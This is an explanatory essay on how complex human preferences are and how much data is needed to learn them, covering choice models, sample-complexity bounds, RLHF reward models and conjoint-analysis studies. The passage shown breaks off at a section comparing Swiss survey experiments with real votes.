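# How complex human preferences are in practice, and what that implies for learning them

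## Choices, preference models and four meanings of complexity

Preference learning means inferring people's preferences from their choices. Market researchers use it to forecast which products will sell, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to train systems to give answers that people like better. In both fields, a learner sees a small number of choices and has to predict a very large number of others, which is possible only if preferences follow a fairly restricted pattern. There is a good deal of evidence that choices follow such a pattern. People often attend to a few attributes (properties on which options differ, such as price, battery life or the tone of an answer), drop most options early, or decide for a single reason. It is much less clear whether this simplicity comes from the preferences themselves or from the situations in which researchers collected the choices.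 If it comes from the situations, it may not last when they change.

### From choices to utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person judges one thing better than another. Researchers can observe only what the person picks, not the evaluation itself. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) represents each observed choice as a triplet of the context, the chosen option and the rejected option. For example, a shopper who picks phone A over phone B on a web page supplies one triplet. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without any reference to mental states, but the encyclopedia notes that most economists did not go that far.

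A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Only the order of the numbers matters, so a function that gives three phones the values 3, 2 and 1 represents the same preferences as one that gives them 900, 20 and 1. For such a function to exist, the person must be able to compare any two options, and the comparisons must be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

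Actual choosers are less consistent. Someone may take phone A on Monday and phone B on Tuesday, so statistical work mostly deals in probabilities of choice. The standard model for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It is the two-option case of the logit model:

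P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

Suppose phone A has utility 5 and phone B has utility 4. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the person takes A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73 times in 100. A difference of 2 gives 88 times in 100, and no difference gives 50. Adding ten to both utilities changes nothing, but doubling both moves the prediction from 73 to 88, so utilities in this model represent both which option the person prefers and how reliably they pick it. AI researchers often call the same form of choice Boltzmann rationality, as Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They put a multiplier on the utilities. When the multiplier is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, the chance that they pick the option with lower utility falls toward zero.

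Eight phones make 28 possible pairs, so a table with a separate probability for each pair needs 28 numbers. The Bradley–Terry model needs only seven, because it gives each phone one utility and fixes one of the eight at zero. But Fang and colleagues point out that no set of utilities can represent preferences that form a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

### Eight phones and three rules

Now suppose the eight phones are all the combinations of three yes/no attributes: low price, long battery life and a good camera. An additive model gives each attribute a part-worth, the amount it adds to a phone's utility. A phone's utility is the sum of the part-worths of the attributes it has, so the model needs three free numbers instead of seven.

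Suppose the part-worths are 4 for a low price, 3 for long battery life and 2 for a good camera. A cheap phone with neither of the other advantages scores 4, and an expensive phone with both scores 5. The buyer chooses the expensive phone because its battery and camera make up for its price. A rule that allows this is compensatory, and one that doesn't is non-compensatory. The best-known non-compensatory rule is the lexicographic rule, named after the ordering of words in a dictionary. A buyer using it compares the phones on the most important attribute and goes to the next only to break a tie. If price comes first, the buyer takes the cheap phone here without looking at battery or camera. Another non-compensatory buyer might refuse every phone with a short battery life.

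The table sets the compensatory and lexicographic rankings beside a second additive model, with part-worths of 4, 2 and 1.

| Phone | Score with 4, 3, 2 | Score with 4, 2, 1 | Lexicographic rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, long battery life, good camera | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Cheap, long battery life | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Cheap, good camera | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Cheap only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Long battery life, good camera | 5 | 3 | 5 |
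| Long battery life only | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Good camera only | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| None of the three | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The part-worths 4, 2 and 1 reproduce the lexicographic ranking exactly. If two phones differ on price, the cheap one leads by 4, and the other can make up at most 2 + 1 = 3 on battery life and camera. If they tie on price, the one with better battery life leads by 2, and the other can make up at most 1 on the camera. Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* gives the general condition for yes/no attributes: each weight must exceed the sum of all the smaller ones. Weights that double at each step always meet this condition, but they grow fast. With 16 attributes, the largest weight would be 32,768 times the smallest, and *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (Yee, Dahan and colleagues, 2007) notes that this ratio would severely strain any regression.

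An additive model can therefore fit a buyer's choices perfectly without showing whether the buyer ever traded anything off. A near-perfect fit doesn't show this either. In the table, the 4, 3, 2 buyer and the lexicographic buyer disagree about only one pair out of 28, in which a cheap phone with neither of the other advantages is compared with an expensive phone that has both. Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009), in *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, warn that an additive model is likely to fit well even when people follow a non-compensatory process.

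Şimşek found a similar overlap in 51 datasets on subjects from biology to sport. The task was to judge which of two objects scores higher on some measure, not to state a preference. On average, only 17% of a dataset's fitted linear models had weights that met the condition. Yet once the attributes were all yes/no, deciding by the first attribute on which two objects differed gave the same answer as the full weighted sum for 96% of pairs in the median dataset.

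The overlap makes it hard to sort people by the rule they use. Yee and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Bröder had 40 people choose between options with four attributes, then compared an additive model with unrestricted weights to one whose weights halved at each step and one with equal weights. Bröder classified 28% of the people as non-compensatory and nobody as an equal weigher, and could not classify the other 72%. A common remedy is to cap the ratio between any two weights, typically at four, and count only the capped model as compensatory. This separates the rules when there are four or more yes/no attributes, but not when there are three, because the halving weights 4, 2 and 1 fall within the cap.

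The equivalence between additive and lexicographic rules also fails when attributes vary continuously. Under an additive rule, a better camera can outweigh a small enough price difference, however large the weight on price. Debreu showed in 1954 that lexicographic preferences over continuous attributes have no utility function, additive or otherwise, and *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) discusses this result.

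### Four meanings of "complex"

Researchers who call preferences simple or complex may mean any of four things, and the phone buyers come out differently under each.

Complexity can mean **the number of attributes that matter**. The lexicographic phone buyer uses three. Price alone settles 16 of the 28 pairs, battery life settles 8 and the camera settles the last 4, so an observer with a modest sample might well conclude that only price matters. The count also depends on what may serve as an attribute. Mandler shows that about log₂ n yes/no criteria, applied one after another, can represent any ranking of n options. Three are therefore enough for any ranking of eight phones. But a criterion may have to be an arbitrary grouping, such as "one of these four phones", that corresponds to nothing on the label.

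**The number of shared factors across people.** A low-rank model treats each person's preferences as a weighted mix of a few shared patterns, or factors. The effective dimension is the number of independent factors needed to predict choices about as well as the best available model does. If one buyer cares only about price, another only about batteries and a third only about cameras, each has simple preferences, but the model needs three factors to describe the group. It needs only one factor for a thousand buyers who all use the weights 4, 3, 2, because their preferences are identical.

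*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. It learns a small set of shared scoring functions from many users' comparisons of AI answers, and for a new user it fits only the weights on those functions. The number of functions needed depends partly on which weights are allowed. LoRe's weights cannot be negative, so one function cannot serve both a user who likes long answers and a user who dislikes them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) dropped that restriction and tested both versions on artificial users designed to have conflicting tastes. With negative weights allowed, one function predicted 89% of held-out choices, the same as two functions under LoRe's restriction. One function under the restriction predicted 51%, about as well as a coin toss.

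**One meaning of complexity is the number of distinct rules a model class allows.** There are 40,320 ways to rank eight phones without ties. If each attribute may count for or against a phone, additive models can produce 96 of those rankings, and 48 of them are lexicographic. Hauser and colleagues count 3²³, or about 94 billion, possible screening rules for products with 23 yes/no features. Yee and colleagues report that, for 32 smartphones that vary on 16 feature levels, an arbitrary ranking has less than a 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ chance of fitting any lexicographic order. The size of the class affects how many choices a learner needs, but it is a property of the learner's model. A buyer's fixed rule doesn't become more complicated when an analyst considers more alternatives to it.

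**The dependence of choice on context.** A context effect is a change in how someone chooses between the same options, caused by the other options available, the wording or the way of asking. For example, a buyer might use the lexicographic rule when scrolling through a crowded web page and the 4, 3, 2 rule when comparing two phones at home. Both rules use three attributes, have an additive form, and are easy to learn from choices made in their own setting. Predicting the buyer's choices across settings requires both rules and some idea of what triggers each.

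The example is plausible. Hauser and colleagues list time pressure and large numbers of products and features among the conditions that make people more likely to use simple rules, and a final choice after initial screening among those that make them less likely to. The usual extension of Bradley–Terry to larger sets of options rules out some of this dependence on context by assuming that a third phone does not change the odds between the first two. Some philosophers hold a stronger view, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people construct their overall preferences when someone elicits them. If so, there may be no context-free rule to find.

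### Reward models and unfamiliar conditions

AI developers use the same method when they train a chatbot on human feedback. Annotators read two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, typically a neural network, then learns to score answers so that the annotators' choices are as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The training penalty for one comparison is log(1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score)), which is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

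*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that preferences are transitive, that quality lies on a single scale and that it doesn't matter who is judging. It says real data often violate these assumptions. Tan and colleagues object more broadly that matching an AI system to a person's rewards treats preferences as static, complete and independent of context.

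Pukdee and colleagues proved that when the assumptions are false, training still has a definite target, which is the set of scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the true ones, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the data. Pairs that never appear get no weight, so the result guarantees nothing about them. Choices are out of distribution when they are made under different conditions from the training choices. Suppose a shop never displays the phone whose only merit is its low price next to the expensive phone with a long battery life and a good camera. A lexicographic buyer and a 4, 3, 2 buyer who make no slips will choose identically there, so more data from that shop can't distinguish them. A single purchase could distinguish them in a shop that displays those two phones side by side.

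## How complexity determines the amount of data a learner needs

Without any assumptions about the form of a person's preferences, a learner may need to observe more choices than anyone could make in a lifetime, but with the right assumptions a few hundred may be enough. The number of observations a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence is called its sample complexity. To keep this number manageable, preference learning relies on the bounded-complexity assumption that preferences belong to a class of rules small enough to learn from a feasible amount of data.

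### Fifty features, four of which matter

Suppose a chatbot user prefers short answers in some contexts and long ones in others. Fifty yes/no features describe the context, such as whether the user is at work, is typing on a phone or has asked about health, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible contexts, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. If the preference can depend on the features in any way at all, the learner can't infer the user's choice in one context from choices in others, so it can only memorise. If contexts are drawn uniformly at random, the learner must see about 80% of them to reach 90% accuracy, because it guesses half of the rest correctly. That takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ examples.

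Now suppose only four of the 50 features matter, though the learner doesn't know which. There are C(50,4) = 230,300 ways to pick four features. Four yes/no features make 16 cases, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to assign "short" or "long" to them. That gives at most 230,300 × 65,536 rules, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁰.

If the user never slips, the learner can simply pick any rule that fits every example so far. A rule that is wrong more than 10% of the time has less than a 0.9 chance of fitting one random example, and less than a 0.9ᵐ chance of fitting m of them, which is below e^(−0.1m). The chance that any bad rule survives is at most this figure times the number of rules. To keep that chance under 5%, it is enough to have

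m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ)) = 10 × (23.44 + 3.00)

where N is the number of rules, ε the error allowed and δ the chance of failure allowed. This comes to 265 examples. The table applies the same formula to other assumptions, again for 10% error and 95% confidence.

| What the learner assumes | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|
| Four features matter, and it knows which | 141 |
| Four of 50 features matter | 265 |
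| Four of 500 features matter | 358 |
| Eight of 50 features matter | 2,006 |
| All 50 may matter, in any combination | 7.8 × 10¹⁵ |

A learner needs only 93 more examples when 450 irrelevant features are added, but more than seven times as many when the number of relevant features goes from four to eight. It also needs many more examples when users are inconsistent. If no rule fits perfectly, the usual bound for getting within ten percentage points of the best four-feature rule is about 5,400 examples.

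The 10% is a share of the contexts that the learner's examples came from. Suppose one of the four features is whether the user is in distress, and this is true in 2% of the sampled contexts. A rule that is wrong in all of those contexts can still have an error of only 2%. On a crisis line, where most users are in distress, the same rule would be wrong most of the time. If nobody in the sample was in distress, the feature never varied, so a preference that depends on four features would look like it depends on only three.

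### Rankings and weighted sums need similar amounts of data

An additive model's part-worths can take infinitely many values, so counting the possible rules doesn't work. The usual substitute is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples for which each possible pattern of answers matches some rule in the class.

Suppose lexicographic phone buyers all like a low price, long battery life and a good camera, but may rank the three in any order. Each buyer compares a phone that lacks only the low price with two others, one that lacks only the long battery life and one that lacks only the good camera. All four patterns of answers are possible, because price may rank first, last, or between the other two in either order. Three comparisons would need eight patterns, but there are only six orders, so the VC dimension is two.

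The general result comes from linguistics. In Optimality Theory, a grammar is a ranking of constraints, applied lexicographically to choose between candidate forms. Riggle proved in *The Complexity of Ranking Hypotheses in Optimality Theory* that the VC dimension of ranking k constraints is k − 1. For 50 constraints, the VC dimension is therefore 49, far below the upper bound of 214 implied by the number of possible rankings, about 3 × 10⁶⁴.

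*On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* (Schmitt and Martignon, 2006) lets people also differ in whether they like or dislike each attribute. The VC dimension is then exactly n for n yes/no attributes. An additive rule with n free part-worths has the same VC dimension, so by this measure, knowing that a buyer never trades one attribute off against another doesn't reduce the amount of data a learner needs.

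A learner needs much less data if it knows that few attributes matter. In the sample bound that Riggle quotes, cutting the VC dimension from 50 to 4 reduces the data needed by a factor of more than ten, at 10% error and 95% confidence. Ruling out arbitrary interactions also reduces the data needed, because unrestricted rules have a VC dimension of 16 on four yes/no features and 2⁵⁰ on 50 features. Most of the reduction thus comes from having few attributes and combining them without interactions. Restricting the learner further, from weighted sums to strict orders of priority, makes almost no difference.

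These figures are for the worst case, with the least helpful examples and the least lucky learner. Riggle describes a small syllable grammar in which five constraints have 120 rankings but produce only twelve languages. For some inputs, one correct form is enough to identify the language.

### Enough data can still leave a hard search

A learner with enough examples still has to find the rule that fits them. For the four-feature preference this is easy, because a computer can check all 230,300 sets of features. It can be much harder for lexicographic rules. Schmitt and Martignon proved that finding the order of attributes that makes the fewest errors on a list of comparisons is NP-complete. An algorithm that always solved this problem in polynomial time could also be used to solve thousands of other problems in polynomial time, and nobody has found such an algorithm for any of them. Unless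 one exists, no polynomial-time method can guarantee that its number of errors is within a constant multiple of the minimum.

The difficulty comes from inconsistent data. If some order fits every comparison, a simple procedure finds it by choosing the attribute that makes the fewest errors, setting aside the comparisons it settles, and repeating with the rest. Take-the-best, which ranks attributes once by how often each is right, can miss a perfect order. When no order fits perfectly, which is the usual case because real choosers contradict themselves, the simple procedure may make up to n times as many errors as the best order does.

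The problem is manageable for a typical product study. The errors an attribute adds depend only on which attributes come before it, not on their order, so with 16 attributes a program can work through 65,536 sets instead of 2.1 × 10¹³ orders. But with 50 attributes there are 2⁵⁰ sets, or about 10¹⁵.

The amount of data needed also depends on the kind of data. Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, studied sales records, which list what customers bought but not what they turned down. They looked for the lexicographic order that ranks the purchased products as high as possible on average, and proved that a computer can find it in polynomial time. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes, partly because they measure error by how far products move in the ranking. With yes/no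 attributes, a mistake about the tenth attribute moves a product by less than a thousandth of the catalogue. The method assumes that products people like better sell more often, but Fargier and colleagues note that advertising and stock shortages also affect sales.

### Twenty billion demonstrations

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies this kind of reasoning to human values as a whole. It argues that an AI system can learn human values only because evolution shaped human motivation through a few narrow channels. By its calculation, learning values with a thousand independent dimensions would take at least 20 billion demonstrations, in which case "we are doomed". Learning values with ten dimensions would take about 200 times fewer.

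The formula comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner watches an expert, such as a driver, and tries to do as well by the expert's own standards. They assume that the expert's reward in each situation is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1, and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. A reward counts for less the later it comes, by a factor γ per step, so that γ = 0.9 corresponds to looking about 10 steps ahead and γ = 0.99 to about 100. The learner averages the features over m demonstrations and looks for a way of acting that produces the same averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, it falls short of the expert by no more than ε if

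m ≥ 2k × ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

With the post's values of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula does give 21 billion demonstrations for k = 1,000 features and γ = 0.99, and using ten features instead divides that by 177. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, not that fewer would fail.

Far fewer demonstrations were enough in their own experiments. One used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with 64 features and γ = 0.99. By the formula, the learner would need about a billion demonstrations there, but it came close to the expert's performance after a few. In a driving simulator with 15 features, two minutes of driving were enough for the learner to imitate each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. Bounds of this type are often loose. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement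 Learning* (2025) derives one by dividing the learner's initial uncertainty by the least information that a step can provide, and notes that real demonstrations typically provide much more information.

The gap between ten features and a thousand also comes mostly from the method of proof. Abbeel and Ng limit the combined error across all features, so the learner has to estimate each feature more precisely as the number of features grows. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, limit only the largest error on any single feature, which is enough because the feature weights add up to 1. The number of demonstrations needed for their guarantee then grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Syed and Schapire believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's method. The table gives the number of demonstrations that each result shows to be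 enough, ignoring other sources of error.

| Bound | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| Abbeel and Ng, γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Syed and Schapire, γ = 0.9 | 1.1 million | 1.9 million |
| Syed and Schapire, γ = 0.99 | 108 million | 191 million |

In the newer bound, a hundred times as many features require less than twice as many demonstrations. The numbers are still large because ε = 0.1 is a very strict target. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can be as high as 100, so 0.1 is 0.1% of the maximum, not the 10% tolerance the post describes. With a tolerance of 10% of the maximum, Syed and Schapire's bound requires about 19,000 demonstrations for a thousand features and 11,000 for ten.

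So the formula doesn't show that a thousand-dimensional set of values would be impossible to learn. It also doesn't show that a ten-dimensional one would be easy, since both results assume that the learner already has the right features. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) adds that bounds which depend only on the number of features also assume a known model of how the environment works. Without one, the bounds generally depend on the number of possible situations too. The guarantee is only that the learner will perform about as well as the expert in the same environment, which it can do without recovering the expert's actual reward.

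The best objection in the comments on the post also depends on the need for known features. One commenter pointed to language models in which one or a few directions in internal activity control many kinds of bad behaviour, from writing bad code to giving false medical advice. Another replied that such a direction only marks where something falls on a scale the model has already learned. A model probably also has very few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number.

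Sample complexity makes the objection precise. Writing down one of the 1.5 × 10¹⁰ four-feature rules takes 34 bits, but only if the sender and receiver share the list of 50 features. Without the list, the receiver needs a much longer message. The first commenter then suggested that a decent approximation of goodness must fit into eight gigabytes, since language models of that size contain one. By the formula from the chatbot example, a learner would need about 4 × 10¹¹ examples to pick out one rule of that size. A learner could manage with far fewer if it had already learned most of the description elsewhere, such as from the text a language model is trained on before anyone collects human feedback. The low-dimensional argument is reasonable for such a learner, as long as the features it has learned are the ones people's values depend on.

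Another commenter questioned the evolutionary premise, arguing that even if the brain's built-in reward signals are simple, a person's values also depend on a lifetime of experience, which is complex.

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes a test. If about ten dimensions are enough, predictions of people's answers to questions about values should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. A levelling-off would be evidence only about the questions in the test.

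### An exponential cost and thirty core values

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot to score well on a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that no version of RLHF can meet three requirements at once: represent the values of a diverse population, withstand attacks and changed conditions, and need resources that grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. They say that if the first two requirements are strict, the resources needed grow at least as fast as 2ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions of context. They expect this growth to become a problem from about 50 dimensions upward.

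With 50 yes/no dimensions, this is the same problem the memorising learner faced, and it depends on the same assumptions. The 2ᵈ bound would follow if people's values in one context revealed nothing about their values in any other, and if the guarantee had to cover even the worst context. The paper states the bound without deriving it, and its limitations section refers to "complexity sketches" based on worst-case reasoning. If values depend on only a few features of the context, the exponential growth disappears, as it did when only four of 50 features mattered. Sahoo and colleagues call for research that would replace 2ᵈ with a fixed power of d, and that replacement would require such structure.

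Their formal definitions are also too weak to support their conclusion. They call a system representative if its estimated value is close to the population's average. On a scale from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 18,400 people is enough to estimate the average value of a given system to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Recruiting a random sample of humanity is hard, and they are right that today's annotators are far from one, but that difficulty isn't exponential. An average can also hide the disagreement that worries them, as when annotators in San Francisco like a blunt answer that annotators in Tokyo find harmful.

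Robustness here means that the system performs acceptably under all but a small share of possible disturbances. If that share is one in a thousand, about 3,000 random trials without a failure would establish robustness with 95% confidence. The number of trials needed could grow exponentially if the system had to withstand even the worst disturbance or, more realistically, if nobody could draw the trials from the conditions the system will actually meet.

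As one compromise, Sahoo and colleagues propose restricting attention to a core of about 30 values, such as human rights, instead of a million dimensions of cultural preference. They acknowledge that deciding what to leave out is an ethical choice. The restriction also helps less than it seems to, because the exponent in their bound is the number of context dimensions, not the number of values. Thirty values can still conflict in different ways in each of 2⁵⁰ contexts. Even in a fixed context, 30 values that are each either respected or violated make about a billion combinations. An additive rule covers these combinations with only 30 weights, and a rule that also allows every pair of values to interact needs 465.

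Most of the reduction in data therefore comes from assumptions about how the values combine and how much they depend on context. If each of the 30 values depended on at most four of the 50 features, about 300 error-free examples per value, or 9,000 in all, would be enough to learn every value to within 10% error with 95% confidence. If just one value depended on all 50 features in an arbitrary way, learning that value alone would again take more than 10¹⁵ examples.

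## Conjoint studies: how many attributes people weigh

The amount of data a learner needs depends mostly on how many attributes matter and whether they interact. Conjoint analysis can in principle measure both. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes a typical study, in which each person chooses several times between two or more profiles, such as job applicants or political candidates. A profile is a list of attributes, and the researcher sets the level of each one at random. If people choose phones with a two-day battery more often than phones with a one-day battery, the battery is the likely reason, because the phones' other attributes are random. Market researchers adopted the method in the 1970s, and economists, sociologists and political scientists now use it too.

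### From attributes to part-worths

In *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022) studied what kinds of job health workers prefer. They listed ten possible attributes from earlier research and used a qualitative study to cut them to six: salary, training, workload, management, the quality of the health facility and the chance to improve local health. Three attributes had three levels and three had two, which makes 3³ × 2³ = 216 possible jobs and 23,220 possible pairs.

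Nobody can answer 23,220 questions, so Arora and colleagues showed each person seven pairs, selected to make the estimates as precise as possible. People could also choose to stay in their current job. Many researchers use an orthogonal design, in which the levels of different attributes are uncorrelated. This lets them estimate each attribute's effect independently of the others (*From Prompts to Preferences*, 2026). An additive model of the 216 jobs needs only nine part-worths. One level of each attribute counts as zero, which leaves two part-worths for each three-level attribute and one for each two-level attribute.

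To see how the estimation works in a smaller example, suppose a phone costs either $400 or $600, its battery lasts either one day or two, and a researcher collects 100 choices on each of three pairs of phones.

| Pair | Choices of the first phone | Fitted by the logit model |
|---|---|---|
| $400 or $600, same battery | 88 | 85 |
| Two-day or one-day battery, same price | 73 | 76 |
| $400 with one-day battery, or $600 with two-day battery | 60 | 63 |

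In the logit model, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in utility. The first pair alone would give the low price a part-worth of ln(88/12) = 1.99, and the second would give the longer battery one of ln(73/27) = 0.99. The cheap phone's utility should then be 1.00 higher in the third pair, and it should be chosen 73 times, but it was chosen only 60 times. No two part-worths fit all three results exactly, so the researcher takes the values that make the whole set of choices most probable, which are 1.71 for price and 1.17 for the battery.

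These are averages over everyone, and seven answers are too few to estimate one person's part-worths from those answers alone. If someone picks the longer battery in all four battery questions, the fit keeps improving as the part-worth grows, so the estimate is infinite. Hierarchical Bayes estimation avoids this by assuming that people's part-worths follow a distribution, usually a bell curve, around a common average. The researcher estimates the average, the spread and each person's part-worths together. With an average of 1.17 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable part-worth for someone who always picks the longer battery is 1.76. Someone who picks it once in four questions would get −1.10 from their own answers alone but 0.08 under hierarchical Bayes.

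According to *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), the method gives better estimates for people who have answered few questions. But it also pulls those estimates toward the average, so people with unusual tastes look more ordinary than they are.

Researchers usually compute an attribute's importance by dividing the gap between its best and worst levels by the sum of the gaps for all attributes. In the phone example, price has an importance of 1.71/(1.71 + 1.17) = 59% and the battery 41%. These figures depend on the levels the researcher picked. If the expensive phone had cost $800, and each dollar counted the same, the gap for price would have been 3.42 and its importance 75%, with no change in anyone's preferences.

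### Adding more attributes

Importances add up to 100% however many attributes are on the list. *Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) reports pre-registered experiments that varied the length of the list to find out how many attributes people can handle. People chose between two candidates for the US Senate, always described by party, age and positions on same-sex marriage and health care. Some people also saw up to 35 filler attributes, such as the name of a famous relative.

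The fillers had to be attributes that people don't associate with the four core ones. If a profile leaves out a candidate's view on same-sex marriage, voters may guess it from the candidate's party, and party will then seem to matter more. Bansak and colleagues call this masking. To avoid it, they first asked 2,489 people to guess the values of 16 possible fillers from the core attributes, and kept the five that people could not guess. They later added more fillers without this test, choosing ones they had good reason to think were unrelated.

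A second study, on hotel rooms, used up to 18 fillers that guests might well care about, such as the material of the pillows. The table shows the effect of each core attribute, measured as how many percentage points more often people chose a profile with it. The Senate figures come from an online panel of 2,786 people who each judged 15 pairs.

| Attribute | Effect with no fillers | Effect with fillers |
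|---|---|---|
| Candidate from own party | 19.7 | 14.6 (25 fillers) |
| Candidate shares view on same-sex marriage | 19.0 | 12.2 (35 fillers) |
| Candidate shares view on health care | 14.6 | 9.0 (25 fillers) |
| Free standard internet, not paid fast internet | 30.3 | 13.1 (18 fillers) |
| Ocean view, not mountain view | 17.5 | 8.2 (18 fillers) |
| King bed and small couch, not queen bed and large couch | 9.8 | 3.7 (18 fillers) |

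Bansak and colleagues consider the declines modest because the attributes' effects keep roughly the same relative sizes. They attribute the declines to satisficing, which means using shortcuts to save effort. That explanation fits the Senate study, because a careful voter has no reason to weigh a candidate's famous relative. The loss of a quarter to nearly two-fifths of each effect therefore probably reflects inattention.

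The hotel study is harder to interpret, because guests who weighed every attribute perfectly would show a similar decline. If a guest gives every yes/no attribute equal weight and makes no errors, each attribute raises the chance of choosing a room by 27 percentage points when there are four attributes. When there are 22, each raises it by only 12, because the other attributes decide more of the choices. So a drop of more than half in these effects is compatible with people using many of the extra attributes. This calculation doesn't directly predict the similar decline that Bansak and colleagues found when people rated each room separately, so inattention probably also played some part.

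In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* (2018), the same team also gave people as many as 30 choice tasks and found a detectable but quite limited increase in satisficing.

Eye-tracking helps explain why the results hold up. At Duke University in 2019, researchers recorded where 122 people looked during 120 choices between presidential candidates. In a table with two candidates and five attributes, people looked at about 7 of the 10 cells. With three candidates and eleven attributes, they looked at about 15 of 33, or five per candidate. The effect of a candidate's support for gun control was 52 points in the small table and 46 in the large one. Overall, people looked most at three policy positions, which also had the largest effects on choice.

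The match was weaker for individuals, with a median correlation of 0.32 between how often a person looked at each attribute and how well it explained their choices, though rankings based on 20 choices per table are noisy. The sample was also 86% Democratic or Democratic-leaning. In a smaller eye-tracking study, *Lost in the crowd?*, 32 people chose between conventional and complementary medicine. Between 88% and 100% of them looked at every attribute when there were three, but about half did when there were eight.

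### Attributes that people seem to ignore

Attribute non-attendance means ignoring an attribute when making a decision. Researchers can ask people which attributes they ignored, but the answers vary with the type of survey. In *Mode and Frame Matter*, about 11% of internet panel members who said they had not considered everything reported ignoring cost, compared with 24% of such people surveyed another way.

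Researchers can instead infer non-attendance from the choices. They assume that people fall into groups that each ignore a different set of attributes, fix the part-worths of the ignored attributes at zero, and estimate the size of each group. Four attributes give 2⁴ = 16 possible groups. With such a model, *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice* found that 9% of its Chinese respondents considered all four attributes of a vaccine and 73% ignored price. Its figures imply that the average person used 2.3 of the four.

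The share of people who use every attribute also depends on how the researcher builds the pairs. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, asked 1,432 Australians to choose between states of health described by five attributes, such as mobility and pain. Depending on the design, 22% to 28% used all five. When two of the five were the same in both options, which makes a pair easier to compare, 28% to 54% did. Some people probably did ignore attributes, since those the model classed as ignoring all five spent about half as long on the choices as those it classed as using all five.

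But the estimates also depend heavily on the model. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics* analysed choices about livestock markets with two models that grouped people by the attributes they used. The first model included groups that used a single attribute, and 77% of people fell into the group that looked only at the market fee. The second had groups that used pairs of attributes instead, and its largest group, with 32% of people, looked at the fee and a fenced shed. After a reminder to pay attention, the share who used every attribute rose from 6% to 18% in the second model and stayed below 1% in the first.

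Arora and colleagues found a more basic problem with the usual model, which gives everyone who uses an attribute the same part-worth for it. If most people care a lot about training and one person cares a little, a part-worth of zero may fit that person better than the common value, so a weak preference can be mistaken for none. Using this model, they estimated that all 202 community health workers ignored salary, 83% ignored workload and 72% ignored the chance to improve local health. When they let part-worths vary from person to person, they estimated that 68% ignored workload and nobody ignored any other attribute.

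Summed across the six attributes, the rates imply that the average community health worker used about two attributes in the first model and 5.3 in the second, which also fits the answers considerably better. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their model and say that their rates of non-attendance may be upper limits.

So the low counts partly reflect an assumption that tastes don't vary. But some non-attendance remained in the flexible model. Among 40 administrators and other staff who don't see patients, the estimates imply that people weighed 3.5 attributes on average. With seven choices per person, it is also hard to tell a weak taste from none.

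### Comparisons with real behaviour

Until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities decided by secret ballot whether individual immigrants could become citizens. They received leaflets that gave each applicant's origin, age, education and a few other facts. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared these votes with a 2014 survey of 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities, who judged invented applicants described by the same seven attributes.

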